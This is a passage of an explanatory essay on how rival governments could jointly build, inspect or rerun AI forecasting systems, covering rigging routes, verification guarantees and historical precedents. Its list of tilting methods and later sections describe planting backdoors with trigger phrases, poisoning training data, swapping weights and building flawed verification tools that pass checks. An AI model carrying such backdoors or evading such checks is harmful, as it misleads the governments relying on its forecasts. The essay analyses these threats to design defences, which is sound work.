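# AI forecasting systems that rival governments build together or check for themselves

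## What a shared forecasting system is and how one could be rigged

An AI forecasting system consists of an AI model, the sources it searches, and the rules that turn its answers into a probability. A user might ask whether a ceasefire will hold until June and get back a number between 0 and 100 per cent. A forecasting system is shared if rival governments build it together, let each other's inspectors examine it, or run it separately on their own machines to see whether the results agree. Such systems have been proposed because a government that hears a rival's assessment of a danger has long had reason to suspect that the rival has exaggerated it or played it down. When the assessment comes from a computer, the government may also worry that whoever built the system arranged the answer in advance.

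In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI-made assessment nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. A false report circulated in the US military that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it. According to Schuler's (2026) summary of their account, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, so readers took it for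 an ordinary one.

Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, in The Maritime Executive, reports that the ship continued its voyage, and that CNN's sources described similar earlier errors and said there were no joint guidelines for catching them. This account relies on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

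The officials who stopped the boarding could do so because they had access to the material behind the report. Chinese officials could not examine the report or its sources, because it circulated inside the US military and drew on classified intercepts. If the boarding had gone ahead and turned up nothing, US officials could have truthfully explained that a chatbot had made a mistake, but Chinese officials could not have distinguished that explanation from a cover story.

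In the 1970s, long before chatbots, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, built a secret computer model to warn when the United States might be tempted to launch a surprise nuclear attack. The model was called RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret study for the White House by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, reconstructed how it worked. The KGB set the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. A score of 60 meant the Soviet Union was safe from a first strike, 70 meant it had a comfortable margin, and anything under 40 meant it was dangerously inferior. By 1984 the Soviet score stood at 45. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) says the database held 40,000 weighted factors,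 which the KGB had reportedly picked based on what Soviet analysts thought was decisive in the Second World War.

Historians disagree about how much the number mattered. The advisory board suspected that Soviet leaders, nearly all of them engineers by training, would have found a quantified answer credible, but it also wrote that the model's influence on the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, was "not clear". *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020), a study of Warsaw Pact archives, goes further and describes the whole RYAN project as little more than fledgling research and development in November 1983, when the NATO exercise Able Archer supposedly brought the two sides to the brink of war. Even if Miles is right and the computer did not nearly start a war, RYAN is still a good example of a forecast that its subject could not correct. The score depended on which factors the KGB chose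 and how it weighted them. Nobody in Washington could see the list of factors, so nobody there could object that lessons from the Second World War might be a bad guide to American intentions in 1984.

### One question, from wording to published probability

Suppose two rival countries, State A and State B, share a forecasting system that answers 1,000 questions a year. One question is whether State A's navy will board a merchant ship flying State B's flag before 31 December.

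The question must specify whether a boarding counts if the captain consents, if State A sends its coast guard, or if the ship belongs to a company in State B but sails under another country's flag. Someone must also decide, when the year is over, whether the event happened. Each of these choices changes the probability of a "yes" before any forecast is made.

The next step is to search for news. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this type from the investment firm Bridgewater, and that system's design illustrates the remaining steps. The model queries a news database and bases each new query on the results of the last, so a search about boardings may lead to one about sanctions and then to one about a particular strait. The model then receives the retrieved articles as evidence for the forecast, along with the prompt, the written instructions for using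 them. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that the prompt and the choice of news both strongly affect how well a model forecasts.

The model is a language model, a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to follow. Given the question, the prompt and the articles, it produces a few paragraphs of reasoning that end in a probability, such as 6 per cent. It normally picks each next piece of text partly at random from the likely candidates, so a second run on the same question may follow different searches and end at 9 or 16 per cent.

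For this reason, a forecasting system runs the same question several times and combines the answers. Alur and colleagues found single runs unstable because one would miss a key article and another would start from the wrong base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past). A plain average of many runs did surprisingly well. When a language model reviewed all the forecasts and made its own, the result was less accurate than the average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. Their final design gives a supervisor model the narrower job of finding where the runs disagree and searching for facts that might settle the disagreement.

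One adjustment remains before publication. Language models tend to hedge, and Alur and colleagues report that an event with a true chance of 85 per cent may come out at 60. They correct for this with a formula known as Platt scaling. It works on the odds, the probability of the event divided by the probability that it does not happen. If *p* is the combined forecast and *q* the published one, then

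log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a* × log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *b*.

If *a* is above 1, forecasts move away from 50 per cent. If *b* is not zero, every forecast moves in the same direction. The designers choose both numbers by looking at how past forecasts turned out.

Suppose five runs on the boarding question give 4, 5, 6, 9 and 16 per cent. Their average is 8 per cent and their median, the middle value, is 6 per cent. If the designers take the average and set *a* at 1.5 and *b* at zero, the published probability is 2.5 per cent. A competent statistician could defend any of these three figures. The choice is harmless if the parties fix the rule beforehand, but a party that can pick the rule after seeing the five answers can use it to shift the forecast.

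### Weights, training and hashes

The model that States A and B share has 30 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Stored at two bytes each, they fill a file of about 60 gigabytes, small enough for a memory stick. No individual weight has a meaning that a person could look up, so an inspector cannot open the file and find a line about State B.

Training sets the model's weights. The developers start with random numbers, feed in a passage of text, and have the model compute a guess at the next token (a word or a piece of one). They then adjust all the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the correct token more likely. In the running example, they do this for 6 trillion tokens, drawn from about 5 billion documents averaging 1,200 tokens each. This takes about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, by a common rule of thumb of six operations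 per weight per token. A person checking the documents would need about 158 years to glance at them all, at one per second, day and night.

Developers then usually continue training the model with a much smaller set of examples and human ratings, which teach it to follow instructions and answer in a certain way. This late stage can have wide effects. Alur and colleagues suspect that it causes the model's habit of hedging, although nobody set out to teach that.

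A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A standard method turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and changing even a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. If States A and B each hash their copy of the weights and get the same 64 characters, they can be confident that they hold the same 60 gigabytes. State A can also publish the hash of a document today and the document itself next year, and State B can then confirm that State A has not altered it in between. A hash does not show where a file came from or whether its contents are any good, so the states cannot tell from a model's hash whether the model is rigged.

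How much an outsider can check depends on what the developers have released. With an open-weight model, anybody can download the weights, run the model and test it, but the training data usually remain private. With a fully open model, the developers publish the weights, the training data and the code, so an outsider with enough computing power could in principle repeat the training. People often call both kinds "open source", but the difference matters to a suspicious government. State B could test an open-weight model on a million questions and still not know what went into it or why.

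### Where a party could tilt the result

A government could bias forecasts in its favor in many ways, most of which require no special skill in AI.

- It could propose questions that embarrass its rival and object to those that embarrass itself, or press for a wording that makes the likely answer suit it.
- It could add, remove or duplicate training documents. In a collection of 5 billion, 5 million planted articles would make up a tenth of one per cent.
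- It could declare one collection and train on another, or add a short unrecorded stage of training at the end.
- It could plant a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model might forecast normally until a question names a certain strait, and from then on give estimates that are too low.
- It could let inspectors examine one set of weights and then run another.
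- It could change the prompt. An instruction to "give weight to official statements" looks neutral, but it favours whichever state issues more of them.
- It could control what the search returns, by leaving sources out or ranking them. A state with a large press of its own could simply publish the articles it wants the model to find, and never touch the system.
- It could run a question fifty times and report the five answers it likes best, or adjust the final formula. With *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.5, the 8 per cent from the boarding question becomes 12.5 per cent, and every other forecast goes up as well.
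- It could hold back unwelcome forecasts, or settle doubtful outcomes afterwards in whatever way improves the record.

These methods differ greatly in how easy they are to detect. Anyone can see a planted article, though they may not recognise its purpose. Nobody can recognise a backdoor by reading the weights. Swapping the weights after an inspection is a crude method that inspectors can detect at once by comparing hashes, provided they can be sure which file the machine is running.

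### The five guarantees

Before State B relies on a forecast from a system that State A helped build, it needs assurance on five points, and State A needs the same from State B.

1. The data are as declared. Both states hold a complete list of the training documents, with a hash for each and its provenance: a checkable record of where the document came from and what anyone did to it afterwards. This guarantee concerns honesty about the contents of the collection. A truthful list can still describe a one-sided library.

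2. The weights came from those data. The evidence here is a training record, which consists of the saved order of the data, the code, the settings, the random seeds (the starting values for every random choice) and copies of the weights from intermediate points in the run. With such a record State B could attempt a rerun, repeating all or part of the training on its own machines. The best possible outcome is a bit-exact match, identical down to the last binary digit.

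3. The model hides nothing. In other words, it contains no backdoor and no concealed lean on the subjects over which the two states quarrel. The first two guarantees do not deliver this one. If State A slips a few thousand carefully written documents into the collection and State B approves the list without noticing them, the data are exactly as declared, the weights really did come from them, and the trap is in the model all the same.

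4. This forecast came from this model and these inputs. A sound model is no help if the published number came from somewhere else. State B needs evidence that ties each forecast to the approved weights, the agreed wording and prompt, the articles that the search returned, and the full set of runs. Engineers have proposed several ways to supply it. One is attestation, a signed statement by a chip about which software it is running, often in combination with a secure enclave, a part of the chip designed to keep data and programs hidden from the machine's owner. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that a computation was done correctly which reveals nothing else about it. The simplest is for State B to run the same forecast itself.

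5. The system forecasts well. Two measures matter most. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so that of all the events given a 20 per cent chance, about one in five should occur. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, and a lower score is better. Nobody may have tampered with a system, and its forecasts may still be worthless.

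Accurate forecasts, the fifth guarantee, are not enough on their own, because a rigged system could keep an excellent public record and still mislead State B on the questions it most needs answered. Suppose that an honest system would give an event its true probability *p*, and that a rigged one gives *p* + *d* instead. The expected Brier score for that question, where higher scores are worse, rises from *p*(1 − *p*) to *p*(1 − *p*) + *d*². In the running example, suppose State A shifts the forecasts by 10 percentage points, but only on the 20 of the year's 1,000 questions that bear on its dispute with State B. Each of those 20 expected scores gets worse by 0.01, but the average over all 1,000 questions gets worse by only 0.0002, far too little to notice amid the ordinary luck of which events happen. Scoring the 20 questions separately would help if State B knew which ones they were, but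 20 outcomes are very few for detecting a shift of that size.

The five guarantees do not cover every listed way to tilt a result. The fourth can establish that the system answered the agreed question, but not that the question was fair or that the newspapers it searched were accurate. States A and B would have to negotiate those matters, as they would the agenda of a conference.

### Rigging, honest error and unintended slant

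A forecast can wrongly favour one side without anyone having cheated. On the evidence so far, the report about the Chinese ship was an honest error, in which a chatbot produced a false statement and an analyst failed to catch it. The hedging that Alur and colleagues describe systematically pulls forecasts towards 50 per cent, but no one intended it and it serves no government's interest.

A model can also favour one country without anyone intending it. Suppose that State A's newspapers have published ten times as much text online as State B's, and that the developers collect whatever they can find. The model will probably reflect State A's view of the dispute more than State B's. Even if every document is listed and the training record is complete and accurate, State B's diplomats will still conclude from the forecasts that State A designed the model to favour it.

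Honest errors tend to favor each side some of the time, and repeated runs or a second look at the evidence will remove many of them. An unintended slant persists, but nobody has hidden it. Testers can look for it by swapping the names of the two countries in a few hundred invented questions and checking whether the probabilities change when they should not. Deliberate rigging is harder to find because the person behind it can anticipate the test. For example, a backdoor that responds only to a rare phrase would pass the name-swapping test.

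The model's weights don't show whether a bias was deliberate, because the same bias could come from a careless choice of newspapers or a calculated one. A government caught tilting the data would presumably claim it had been careless. Guarantees about data and training help detect tampering, and they also limit what each side can plausibly allege. If State B has approved the list of documents and confirmed that the weights were produced by training on them, it can no longer claim that State A secretly trained on something else. It can still complain that the agreed collection was lopsided, but the two states can address that by changing the collection and training again.

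The right response also depends on the cause. An error calls for a correction, and a slant calls for new data or an agreed adjustment, but rigging breaches the agreement and might end it. States A and B would need to decide before the first forecast how to handle a lean whose origin neither can prove. A workable rule might be to repair it without assigning blame, and to make accusations only when there is concrete evidence, such as a hash that does not match or a training stage missing from the record. The drawback is that a state that made its rigging look like carelessness would lose only the advantage it had gained.

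## Choosing whether to build together, inspect or rerun

States A and B can build their forecasting system jointly, ask a neutral party to build it, let one side build it while the other inspects, or run separate systems on common data. Their choice determines which of the five guarantees State B can check with its own engineers and which it must accept on someone else's word. It also determines how much each state learns about the other.

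### Proposals for a shared system and for parts of one

Writers on AI have described parts of such a system far more often than the whole. The closest thing to a proposal for one model that two rival governments would both trust comes from a July 2024 podcast by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, asked how the US State Department and the Chinese government could come to rely on the same model. He suggested that both could inspect all the training data and then retrain the model from scratch to see whether they got the same weights. Programmers do something similar when they compile published source code and compare the result with the distributed program.

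Shulman thought this too optimistic. People have planted vulnerabilities in open-source projects whose code anybody could read, so exchanging ingredients does not rule out sabotage. He compared the problem to Russian or Chinese agencies inspecting Windows. They can stop buying American software if they find a deliberate flaw, but they cannot be sure of finding every flaw. A trained model could also contain a backdoor. He granted that a fuller record helps, because it gives a saboteur more places to make a mistake.

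He also objected that a country behind in AI has the greatest need to check the leader's model and the least ability to do so, while the leader may refuse to hand over the weights because they give it leverage in bargaining. *When the world's at stake*, an essay in War on the Rocks, raises a similar difficulty about monitoring. It proposes a jointly governed secretariat that would receive tamper-evident records of how rival states' laboratories and data centres use their chips, but would not make forecasts. The essay concedes that a state expecting a decisive lead would have no incentive to join.

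How much the bargaining objection matters depends on which model the forecasting system needs. The 30-billion-parameter model in the running example takes about 10²⁴ operations to train. A modern AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 750,000 hours, so 1,000 such chips would finish in a month. If a chip rents for two dollars an hour, training costs about $1.5 million. A leading state therefore gives away very little by sharing a model of that size, though it would give away a great deal if good forecasts turned out to require its best model.

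Shulman suggested that when one side is ahead, the weaker side could use its own models to cross-examine the stronger side's. Checking an argument is often easier than finding one, so rules such as stating a hypothesis before running the experiment might force a capable but untrusted model to produce accurate answers. State B would get some use out of State A's system this way, but the two states would still lack a forecast that both accept.

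Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), wants as many people as possible to have a technically competent institution that they trust to check AI methods. (Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.) He suggests that many actors with different political affiliations could verify one central project, or that each could train its own truth-seeking AI and see whether the answers converge. He is writing about parties and factions, and does not address the problems of secrecy and sabotage that arise between hostile states. But he also observes that people may support a strong method of finding the truth while they expect it to confirm their beliefs, then oppose it once they learn that it will not. This applies directly to states, so States A and B should settle the arrangement before the system makes any forecasts about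 either of them.

Forethought has since published descriptions of the component tools. *Design sketches* (2026) includes a forecasting tool that would turn a loosely worded question into several precise ones, estimate each, and explain how the answers might differ from what the user had in mind. Forethought expects the tool's main users to be governments, companies and other organisations, and it sees trust, ideally based on a track record, as the central challenge. The companion piece, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, describes neutral AI mediators and an AI auditor that two organisations would hire together. Neither piece proposes a forecasting system that rivals share. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* likewise lists forecasting for institutions and monitoring agreements as separate tools.

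Shulman's work on arms control helps explain why rivals might want a shared assessment. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) asked how states' regulation of AI software would differ from their regulation of nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) then argued that in an AI arms race, the powers with the most optimistic estimates of the danger would be most likely to take the lead, since they would see the least reason for caution. That effect would be weaker if every competitor believed the same risk forecast, but Shulman and Armstrong did not propose a shared forecast. They expected a treaty to require extremely intrusive monitoring of scientists and computers, and suggested that early AI systems might help to enforce safety rules.

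### What each arrangement guarantees

Only scored forecasts can show whether the system forecasts well, so no arrangement can guarantee that in advance. The four arrangements differ in their other guarantees, which are described here from State B's side. Where only one state builds the system, that state is State A.

| Arrangement | Data are as declared | Weights came from those data | Model hides nothing | Forecast came from this model |
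|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint construction | Yes: both choose the documents | Yes, if both keep the training record | No: either side could plant something | Yes, if each side can repeat the runs |
| Neutral builder | On the builder's word, unless it publishes the data | On the builder's word, unless others can rerun the training | No, though the builder has less motive to cheat | On the builder's word, unless it releases the weights |
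| State A builds, State B inspects | Yes, if the list is complete | Only if State B can rerun the training | No | Only if State B can repeat the runs |
| Separate systems on common data | Yes: both hold the collection | Yes, for State B's own system | Partly: planted documents would reach both systems | Yes, for State B's own system |

### Joint construction and the risk of sabotage

In joint construction, engineers from both states choose the documents, write the code and watch the training run. Each state keeps a copy of the weights and the full training record, so neither has to rely on the other's account of how the system was built. State B also could not easily dismiss a forecast as propaganda when its own engineers had approved the system that produced it.

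Rivals have worked this closely before. Norwegian and Russian scientists assess the fish stocks of the Barents Sea together, and American and Russian laboratories have jointly built devices for measuring nuclear warheads. Rival powers also pooled money and expertise on two larger projects, the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). ITER is nine years behind schedule. A jointly built forecasting system would cost far less, but both states would have to approve every decision about the data, so either could stall the project.

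Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of rivals cooperating on technical AI safety research. They do not discuss forecasting systems, but each risk has a counterpart there.

- Joint work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere. Techniques that improve forecasts of a crisis could also help a general staff plan one.
- It may help the rival more than oneself. If State A is ahead, its engineers will end up teaching State B's.
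- It may expose secrets. The example in the paper is a joint study of how AI could be used to attack digital infrastructure, which might require each country to describe its own infrastructure to the other. A question about whether a cyberattack will black out State A's capital has the same drawback, because the best evidence is a list of weak points in the grid.
- It may give a partner the opportunity for sabotage, for instance by planting a backdoor in something that both sides will use.

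The kind of sabotage most relevant to a shared forecasting system is what Bucknall and colleagues call a "verification backdoor". A state that helps write the tool for checking compliance could build in a flaw that lets it cheat and still pass. In the running example, State A might help write the program that compares the declared documents with those used in training, and make it skip files with a certain kind of name. Even if State B then ran the check on its own machines, it would get a false all-clear.

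The suggested remedy is to develop the checking tools in the open and offer large bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find flaws). The bounties give people with no loyalty to either state a reason to look for planted flaws. This works well for ordinary code, because a person who finds a flaw can demonstrate it and both states can confirm it before they pay.

It can fail even there. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system. A contributor who went by the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer. Part of the malicious code was inside test files that no human could read. Freund began to investigate only because logins on his machine were taking half a second too long. Openness made his discovery possible, but nobody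 had found the backdoor by reviewing the code.

Bucknall and colleagues propose bounties only for verification tools, and bounties would not work as well for a model's weights. A bounty hunter could try millions of phrases in search of a trigger, and failing to find one would be weak evidence that none exists. Bounties therefore suit the programs around the model, such as those that compare document lists, record searches and combine the runs. But publishing the search rules and prompts would show anyone who wants to influence the forecasts what to target.

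The paper rates four areas of cooperation by risk. It rates research on verification mechanisms and the writing of common protocols as easier for rivals than shared infrastructure or joint evaluation of models. A jointly built forecasting system most resembles shared infrastructure, which collaborators can tamper with and put to other uses. The tools for checking the system fall under verification. By these ratings, States A and B have a better case for jointly building the checking tools than the model.

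### A neutral builder: the acid-rain model

With a neutral builder, the two states don't have to expose their engineers and methods to each other. Each state could also give the builder confidential information that it would not show its rival. Forethought imagines mediators of this sort that keep each side's secrets from the other, but says the security needed for high-stakes uses does not exist today.

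The best precedent is RAINS, a computer model of acid rain from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna. Scientific bodies from twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, founded the institute in 1972 so that researchers from East and West could work on common problems. In the 1980s its staff built RAINS to help European governments decide how much each country should cut its sulphur emissions.

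For each square on a map of Europe, the model computed how much sulphur came down:

*D*ⱼ = *t*₁ⱼ*E*₁ + *t*₂ⱼ*E*₂ + … + *b*ⱼ.

Here *D*ⱼ is the sulphur landing in square *j*, *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the emissions of countries 1 and 2, *t*₁ⱼ is the share of country 1's emissions that the wind carries to that square, and *b*ⱼ is the background amount that the model does not attribute to any country. A separate part of the model estimated how much each further cut would cost each country. The computer could then search for the cheapest set of cuts that kept every square below a chosen limit.

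The limits came from critical loads, the amounts of acid that local soils and lakes can absorb without harm. Many places were so far above theirs that governments considered partial targets. One target was to close 60 per cent of the gap between 1990 deposition and the critical load. If a square received 2.0 grams of sulphur per square metre in 1990 and could tolerate 0.5 grams a year, the gap was 1.5 grams. Closing 60 per cent of it meant cutting annual deposition by 0.9 grams, to 1.1.

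Governments had several ways to check the results. They supplied much of the data on their own energy use and ecosystems, their experts reviewed the inputs, and IIASA distributed a version of its model that ran on a personal computer. Groups at the Stockholm Environment Institute and Imperial College London ran their own models, so delegates could see where the results differed.

RAINS changed the form of the agreement. The first Sulphur Protocol, in 1985, required the same 30 per cent cut from every party. The second, signed in Oslo in 1994, gave each country its own ceiling. Negotiators started from the 60 per cent calculation, but it did not determine the outcome because several governments held out for smaller or later cuts than the model had assigned them.

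Two weaknesses of this arrangement would also affect AI forecasting systems. Because governments supplied the data, a government that wanted a lighter burden had a reason to distort its figures, and IIASA's neutrality could not prevent that. Similarly, an honest builder could train a forecasting model on documents that State A had doctored. The builder also needs funding. The Reagan administration ended US government support for IIASA in 1982, and either state could put similar pressure on a forecasting institute whose results it disliked.

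States A and B would also have to find a competent builder that both accept. American and Chinese companies train most of the strongest models, but they are ruled out if the rivals are the United States and China. The states would have more choice for a model of moderate size, and full openness matters more here than the builder's nationality. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model in the running example.

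### One side builds and the other inspects: the seabed-mining model

If State A builds and State B inspects, State A pays for the training and State B pays for its inspectors and perhaps for a rerun. State A reveals its data, its methods and possibly its weights. State B also reveals its concerns through the topics that its inspectors test most carefully.

In the 1970s a model that one side had built helped break a deadlock at the United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea. Delegates were negotiating what companies should pay for the right to mine nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese from the deep seabed. Developing countries wanted large payments to an international authority, and industrial countries, whose companies would do the mining, wanted small ones. Nobody had run such a mine, so each side could predict whatever profits suited its position.

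J. D. Nyhart and his team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a cost model of a seabed mine in 1978. Delegations from other countries had good reason to be suspicious, because the US government had funded the work and it was done at an American university. Quaker and Methodist groups arranged seminars where delegates could question the team and try different assumptions. James Sebenius, who worked on the talks for the US delegation, later made the episode a well-known case in the study of negotiation.

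Roger Fisher and William Ury recount the effect in *Getting to Yes*, their 1981 book on bargaining. India had proposed that companies pay $60 million per site at the start, and the United States wanted no initial fee. The model showed the Indian delegate that a fee due five years before a mine earned anything would make mining almost impossible. If investors require a return of 15 per cent a year, $60 million paid five years early costs the project as much as $121 million paid on the day of the first sale. The American delegates, who had relied mainly on figures from mining companies, learned that a mine could afford some initial fee, and both sides changed their positions.

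The 1982 Convention included the financial terms, with an annual fee of $1 million and a choice between two ways of sharing the later proceeds. The model had helped delegates agree on the economics of a mine, but a later US government refused to sign the treaty, largely because of the wider rules on seabed mining. A 1994 agreement set most of the financial terms aside.

Payments have since come up again, and MIT has again supplied a model, this time for the International Seabed Authority, which the Convention created. MIT Materials Systems Laboratory's *Development of an Economic Model* (2022) explains that the authority hired the laboratory to study how different payment systems would affect both the authority and the mining contractors. In March 2020 the authority asked interested parties to comment on the assumptions, and Kirchain, Roth and colleagues' *Report to the International Seabed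 Authority* (2020) reviews the replies and updates the analysis.

An inspection can be weak if the inspectors cannot open the model. When MIT Materials Systems Laboratory (2022) compared its model with others, it could not open the model behind a report from the German economics ministry, so it worked from the report, a data form that ministry representatives filled in, and their answers to questions. That was adequate between parties who had no reason to deceive each other. If State B's inspectors received only a report and a completed form from State A, they would have none of the guarantees an inspection is meant to provide.

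The Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues describe, is a better precedent for hostile parties. It lets states fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The observed country may examine the aircraft beforehand or provide its own. States A and B could likewise approve a set of test programs in advance, so that State B's inspectors could answer the agreed questions about the model without copying everything they saw. But State A would then know every test beforehand and could design a backdoor to pass them all.

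Forethought's AI auditor is a more ambitious version. The two parties would agree on the questions, the auditor would review one party's confidential records and report to both, and the operator would then delete the records. State B would need a reason to trust the auditor, which is itself an AI model that somebody built. Forethought suggests studying whether engineers could prove exactly what code is running on a computer in the same room as both parties. It considers the most useful versions of this technology hard to achieve.

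### Separate systems on common data: the test-ban data centre

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, is the clearest example of rivals sharing data but judging it for themselves. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviews it alongside three earlier test-ban treaties for lessons about AI. The treaty has not entered into force, but its organisation in Vienna already operates most of a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories. They record tremors, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air and traces of radioactivity. An International Data Centre publishes lists of the events it detects and gives the raw recordings to any member state that wants them. Under the treaty, each state decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

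Access to common recordings can let a government check what a rival has done without taking the rival's word or inspecting its site, as happened in 1997. On 16 August that year, instruments picked up a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site, and US officials suspected a secret test. Seismologists outside government examined recordings from several countries and placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the site. In November the CIA accepted that it had not been a nuclear explosion.

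States A and B could follow the same pattern by agreeing on a set of training documents and a daily news feed, then each building and running its own system. State B would know who had trained its model and which weights were on its machines, and it would reveal nothing about its methods. A leading state could keep its best model to itself. The drawback is that this requires a second training run and a second team of engineers.

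The common data can still be attacked. If State A has planted 5 million documents in the collection, State B will train its own model on them. A supplier can also cut off the data. After an explosion at a Russian missile test range in August 2019, several Russian stations that monitor radioactivity stopped transmitting to Vienna, and a Russian official said that sending the data was voluntary.

The two states would also have two forecasts instead of one, and would need to know how large a difference should worry them. The five runs on the boarding question gave 4, 5, 6, 9 and 16 per cent. Their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 4.8 points, so the average of five runs has a standard error of 4.8/√5, or about 2.2 points. Two identical systems that nobody had tampered with could differ by up to about 6 points by chance. With 50 runs each, chance would seldom produce a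 gap of more than 2 points.

Even a persistent difference between the forecasts of two differently designed systems may have an innocent cause. The engineers could look for it by exchanging parts, starting with the search results. If State A's model gives State B's forecast when it uses the articles State B's search found, the difference comes from the search. If State A's forecast doesn't change, the engineers can exchange prompts next, and then the rules for combining runs.

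Shulman and Finnveden both hope that separately trained truth-seeking systems will converge, which Shulman compares to scientists of different religions agreeing on the age of the dinosaurs. Convergence would be good evidence that neither state had tampered with its own system, but weaker evidence that the forecast was right, because two models that learned from the same documents will share the errors in those documents.

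### Why earlier models were easier to trust

Delegates in all these precedents could read the models, or at least the parts that mattered to them. Every number in RAINS had a real-world meaning, so a British official who thought the model attributed too much of Norway's acid rain to British power stations could find that share and compare it with measurements. The seabed model listed the costs of ships, processing plants and labour. Its modern successor is just as open to challenge. Thaler (2024), in *Updated financial model for deep-sea mining makes more sense, fewer dollars*, questioned its manganese prices on a marine-science blog without needing anyone's permission.

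Nobody can read a language model's weights in this way. State B's delegates could change an article and see how the forecast changed, much as the Law of the Sea delegates tried out different fees, but they could not trace the calculation behind the change. The older models also dealt mostly with costs, winds and shock waves. Rivals have less reason to disagree about these than about each other's intentions.

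Some researchers want AI systems to reason with explicit models again. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues define a system with three parts. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave, a safety specification states what must hold true, and a verifier supplies a guarantee that the AI system meets the specification in the world the model describes. The definition allows for one world model or several, so two rivals, State A and State B, could each contribute one and accept a proposed action only if it was safe according to both. That would help them most where they disagree about how the world works, since neither would have to give up its own view. The definition is meant to guarantee that an AI system is safe, and it does not call for world models agreed between governments.

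Scientist AI is closer to a forecasting system. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed it in 2025 as a safer kind of AI that would have no goals of its own. It would generate theories to explain what it observed and use them to answer questions with probabilities, so a user could in principle examine the theories behind a forecast. Hostile governments would still need an arrangement for sharing control of it.

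Neither approach can yet replace the language model in the running example. Bucknall and colleagues judged existing methods of mathematical proof to be severely underdeveloped for language models. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed as research areas both world models with formal guarantees and high-confidence assurance that a system is what its developers claim.

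For now, two governments that expect to quarrel would probably do best to combine the arrangements. They could assemble the training documents together and develop the checking tools in the open, with bounties for anyone who finds a flaw. Each could then train the model on its own machines from the same recipe, compare the result with its rival's, and run every forecast itself, so neither would have to trust the other's engineers or computers. State A's best remaining way to influence State B's model would be through the documents they had both approved, so most of the hard negotiation would be over those.

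## Agreeing on the training data and recording where it came from

Even if States A and B train the model on separate machines, they have to share the documents that go into it. They must choose about 5 billion documents, remove those neither wants, and end up with two identical copies of the collection. Making the copies identical is easy. Making sure the documents are harmless is much harder, because a few hundred bad ones can go unnoticed among 5 billion, and making the collection fair to both countries is harder still.

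### From nominations to a frozen collection

The two states could proceed as follows.

1. Each state nominates sources, such as newspapers, court records, parliamentary debates and web archives. It nominates a whole source for a stated period, because a state that could pick single articles could compose a false picture out of true reports.
2. Both states download every source separately and compare the results, since some websites show different text to visitors from different countries. They keep the text itself and not a list of links, because anybody can buy a web address that has lapsed and put new text there.
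3. Both run the same filters to remove duplicates, spam and personal data. A filter is a program, so each state can check that the same documents survive on its own machines.
4. Each state screens what is left and may strike out some of the other's sources.
5. Each state hashes every document and writes a provenance entry for it.
6. The states combine the hashes into one fingerprint, publish it on an agreed date, and change nothing afterwards.

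Publishing the filters could help outsiders write text that gets past them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, point out that developers of fully open models give outsiders this help by revealing their sources and tools. States A and B could publish only the hash of the filter program at the start and the program itself after the freeze. This would make it harder for third parties to get text past the filters, but not for A or B.

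The fingerprint comes from a hash tree, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised in 1979. Imagine a collection of only four documents: a treaty, a newspaper report, a court judgment and a shipping notice. Each state hashes them and gets four strings of 64 characters, *h*₁ to *h*₄. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and hashes the two results together. With H standing for the hashing method,

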